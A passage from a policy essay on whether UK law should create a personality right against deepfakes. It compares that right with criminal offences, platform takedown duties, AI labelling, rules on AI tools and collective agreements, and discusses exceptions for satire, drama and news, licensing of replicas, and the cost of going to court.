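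India has a precedent in the case of the singer Arijit Singh, who sued over unauthorised clones of his voice. Bosher reports that the Bombay High Court recognised rights in his voice, vocal style and mannerisms, and ordered the defendants to remove the infringing material and block access to it. The case shows that a court can decide a claim about a voice without needing a copied recording, but it is weak evidence of how a less famous actor would do, because Indian law gives this protection only to celebrities.

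Proof could still be difficult. The insurer may have bought the voice from a supplier that calls it a blend of many speakers, and the actor can't see what recordings went into it. Bosher argues that a personality right will work only if AI companies must also disclose their training data. Ministers have not agreed to require this.

The woman in the anonymous sexual deepfake would gain less, since making and sharing the video are already crimes and platforms have 48 hours to remove it. She would get a clearer civil claim against the man who made it, if she could find him. A court can order a website to disclose what it knows about an anonymous user (a Norwich Pharmacal order), but he may have signed up with a false name. If he lives in the United States, she may also be unable to enforce an English judgment, because a 2010 federal law stops American courts from enforcing many foreign judgments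 about damaging speech unless they meet American free speech standards.

Some deepfake makers profit enough to be worth suing. Bosher cites one who earned more than $74,000 from unauthorised deepfakes, and a claim for those profits might deter others in the same business.

The right would matter more for images that the criminal law does not cover. Bosher gives the example of a fake image that removes the headscarf of a woman who chooses to wear one. It may humiliate her as badly as a fake nude would, but it does not fit the English definition of an intimate image, so the 48-hour rule does not apply. A right based on consent would cover both this image and a cloned voice in a sexual recording.

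For the politician in the fake defection video, the right would fill a gap, because she would not have to argue that joining a rival party is disgraceful. But it could be too slow to prevent immediate harm. In November 2023 somebody circulated fake audio of Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, backing a pro-Palestinian march on Armistice Day. Khan later said "we almost had serious disorder". A claim for compensation months afterwards would not have eased tensions that weekend.

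She could ask a judge for an urgent order, but under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 a judge normally can't stop publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to win. Showing that is fairly easy if everyone agrees the video is a malicious fake, but much harder if the person who posted it says it was satire. In practice, she and the woman in the sexual deepfake both depend on the platform.

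### What other measures would do

Some technology companies advised ministers to look first at online safety, privacy and criminal law, according to the UK government's report on copyright and AI. OpenAI gave similar advice in its response to the consultation, but accepted that targeted legislation could fill any gaps. The table compares a personality right with five other measures.

| Measure | Cloned voice in an advertisement | Anonymous sexual deepfake | Fake defection video |
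|---|---|---|---|
| Personality right | Stops the advertisement and gets the actor paid | Helps little unless platforms must act | Makes the video unlawful, but courts may be too slow |
| Wider criminal offences | Unlikely to be a police priority | Most of the conduct is already criminal | Punishes the maker, probably after the vote |
| Duties on platforms | No help with a radio broadcast | The quickest way to limit the damage | Quick, but could remove satire too |
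| Labels on AI content | She still isn't paid | Almost no help | Very useful if the maker complies |
| Rules on AI tools | Could block cloning without consent | Stop casual users, not determined ones | Stop casual users, not determined ones |
| Collective agreements | Help only if the company has signed one | No help | No help |

Bosher wants Parliament to make possessing a non-consensual intimate image a crime. Ministers refused, saying it would be too difficult to establish whether the person shown had consented. A civil claim could avoid some of that difficulty, because Parliament could require the defendant to show that he had permission. Longer prison sentences would probably achieve little. The maximum for sharing a fake intimate image is two years, but film piracy continues even though online copyright infringement carries up to ten. The courts also have large backlogs.

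The better argument for criminal offences is their effect on the companies that deepfake businesses rely on. Before creating a sexual deepfake became a crime, the law professor Clare McGlynn predicted that a ban would make it difficult for payment companies, search engines and app stores to keep supporting these businesses. A private right to sue gives a payment company much less reason to drop a customer than a criminal ban does.

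The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the EU's AI Act requires people who use AI to produce deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. But someone who wants to deceive voters with a fake defection video won't disclose that it is artificial.

**Rules on tools** can work quickly when the model runs on the company's own servers. Mishcon de Reya's *Deepfakes of the deceased* describes videos people made with OpenAI's Sora in October 2025, including one of John F. Kennedy joking about the death of the activist Charlie Kirk and a racist one of Martin Luther King. When OpenAI paused depictions of King, it stopped all of Sora's users at once, which King's estate could not have done by suing them one at a time.

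The weakness is that many other tools exist. By 2024 there were 2,298 for swapping faces or matching lips to speech and 1,018 for generating or cloning voices, according to figures Bosher cites. Many models are also free to download. Even with a personality right in law, anyone with a copy could remove its safeguards, and neither the developer nor a court could recall it.

Rules on the mainstream tools can still prevent some abuse. Downloadable image generators had existed for years before the Grok episode, so most of the people who used Grok to alter women's pictures were evidently not determined enough to install one.

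Google argues that if developers are liable for what users make, they will stop designing creative tools for fear that courts will treat them as co-creators. Bosher replies that there is no legitimate reason for an app that undresses people. She is right about those apps, and Parliament has since made it a crime to supply them. But her reply doesn't address general video generators, which have plenty of lawful uses. For those, requiring developers to take reasonable precautions seems fairer than holding them liable for every harmful result.

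Collective agreements set a price, which a statute can't easily do. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* reports that after American actors approved their new contract in June 2026, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections". If Parliament created a personality right, a producer without such a deal would have to negotiate with every actor separately.

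### Satire, drama and news

The main objection to a personality right is that it would restrict free expression. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, told the UK government that even a narrow law "risks inadvertently chilling the fundamental right to freedom of expression". Google called a personality right a threat to creative expression, and the AI company Anthropic asked ministers to "avoid overbreadth". All three have money at stake, but the American Civil Liberties Union, which does not sell films or AI models, opposes the NO FAKES bill in the United States.

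Google probably objects to a broad personality right rather than to any such right, since its subsidiary YouTube supports the NO FAKES bill, which has exceptions for parody and news.

In the British comedy series *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars* (2023), performers did impressions of celebrities living as ordinary neighbours, and software gave them the celebrities' faces. Bosher uses the series to show the limits of passing off, because viewers knew that the celebrities weren't really there. A badly drafted personality right could easily restrict the series, since it copied real people's faces and manner without needing to deceive anyone. The letter's proposals would not affect a stage impressionist, but they could affect the impressionists who now use AI.

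"Mannerisms" is the riskiest word in the signatories' demand. Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026) warns that Parliament would have to think carefully about how to define "style" in law, and mannerisms raise the same difficulty. Parliament could avoid most of this difficulty by treating mannerisms as evidence of whom a replica depicts, rather than as something a person owns separately. An AI figure with McKellen's face, voice and gestures would then count as a replica of him, but a cartoon wizard with a similar walk would not.

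Biographical drama needs its own exception. Bosher acknowledges that a personality right could obstruct biopics, but none of the exceptions she lists is specifically for drama. A director who uses prosthetic make-up to make an actor look like a living minister needs nobody's permission. If he used AI to get the same effect, he might have to persuade a court that his film counts as criticism.

Journalists worry that politicians could misuse new rights. The National Union of Journalists, in its amendment to Equity's motion to the TUC, warned that such rights could become a way "to avoid cases of legitimate public scrutiny". The worry is reasonable, judging by how broadly some MPs describe the problem. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah set out a bill for September 2026 that would ban making a digital twin of a person, including a deepfake, without explicit consent.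 She wrote that "impersonating human likeness to reap revenues or achieve social and political goals" should be illegal. Read literally, this would outlaw most political satire. Her bill would have had exemptions, but the examples she gave were educational research and people who have died.

A politician could use a personality right to suppress satire without winning in court. A minister might complain about a satirical video three days before an election. If the platform can be penalised for leaving up an unlawful replica but loses nothing by removing a lawful one, it will take the video down, and the satirist may get it back a week after the vote. Equity's motion says people should be able to object to "harmful" replicas, but that wording would not protect the satirist, because good satire is often meant to harm a politician's standing.

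Exceptions in the statute would therefore not be enough without some penalty for false complaints and a quick way to restore lawful videos. Courts would also need the power to dismiss weak claims early. Parliament gave them this power in 2023 for lawsuits meant to suppress reporting, but only if the reporting is about economic crime.

### Signing the right away

Equity has objected in the Morning Star to a future in which studios pay once to scan an actor and "then use them forever", calling this "an act of dispossession". A personality right that actors can sell outright might make this worse, and some performers have asked the government for one they cannot assign.

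Old contracts are a less obvious danger. Equity told the consultation that companies rely on terms performers agreed to before the AI era. If an actor signed over "all rights in all media" for a series in 2009, the producer could argue that she had licensed her replica too. A new law could prevent this by recognising consent only if it mentions digital replicas and describes how the producer will use them.

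Bosher proposes compulsory payment for any transfer, but the company would still control the voice. Banning outright sale and limiting each licence to a short term would protect a narrator better. Some stars would earn less, since a studio will presumably pay more to own a face forever than to rent it for five years, but that would harm them less than losing control of her voice would harm a narrator.

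### Takedown and the cost of going to court

Even the current 48-hour rule can be too slow. Bosher reports that one sexual deepfake of Taylor Swift had 47 million views within 24 hours, so a platform could have met the deadline and still removed it after most of the damage was done.

Parliament could extend the rule to every unauthorised replica, with a shorter deadline. This would suit sexual deepfakes much better than political videos, because few people have an honest reason to dispute the removal of a sexual deepfake, while honest disputes over political videos would be common. As a compromise, the platform could immediately attach a notice saying that the politician disputes the video, then take a little longer to decide whether it is satire. Bosher does not trust platforms with such decisions, because they profit when people share the material. But nobody else can act within hours,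 so the practical safeguard is a quick appeal to somebody independent.

Most members of the public can't afford to sue, which weakens the half of Equity's plan meant for them. A cheaper court would help in some cases. Copyright owners can already bring claims for up to £10,000 on the small claims track of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, where the loser does not usually pay the other side's lawyers. If Parliament put the new right in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, as Bosher proposes, it could open that track to people with replica claims. This would suit the actor in the insurance case, who knows whom to sue and wants a fairly modest fee. But the small claims track does not grant urgent orders before trial, so it would not help anyone get a video taken down quickly.

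Equity's members can also share costs. The union has planned large-scale legal action in addition to its data access requests, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*. One successful test case could lead other companies to settle with performers who never go to court.

A schoolteacher whose pupil has cloned her voice has no such organisation to help her with this, and she may not want to sue a child. She needs a public body that will take up her complaint free of charge. Australia has one, the eSafety Commissioner, which can order a website to remove an intimate image within 24 hours. In Britain, Ofcom supervises platforms' systems but does not decide individual complaints about posts. Parliament would have to give that job to Ofcom or a new office, and fund the work, before a personality right would help her much.
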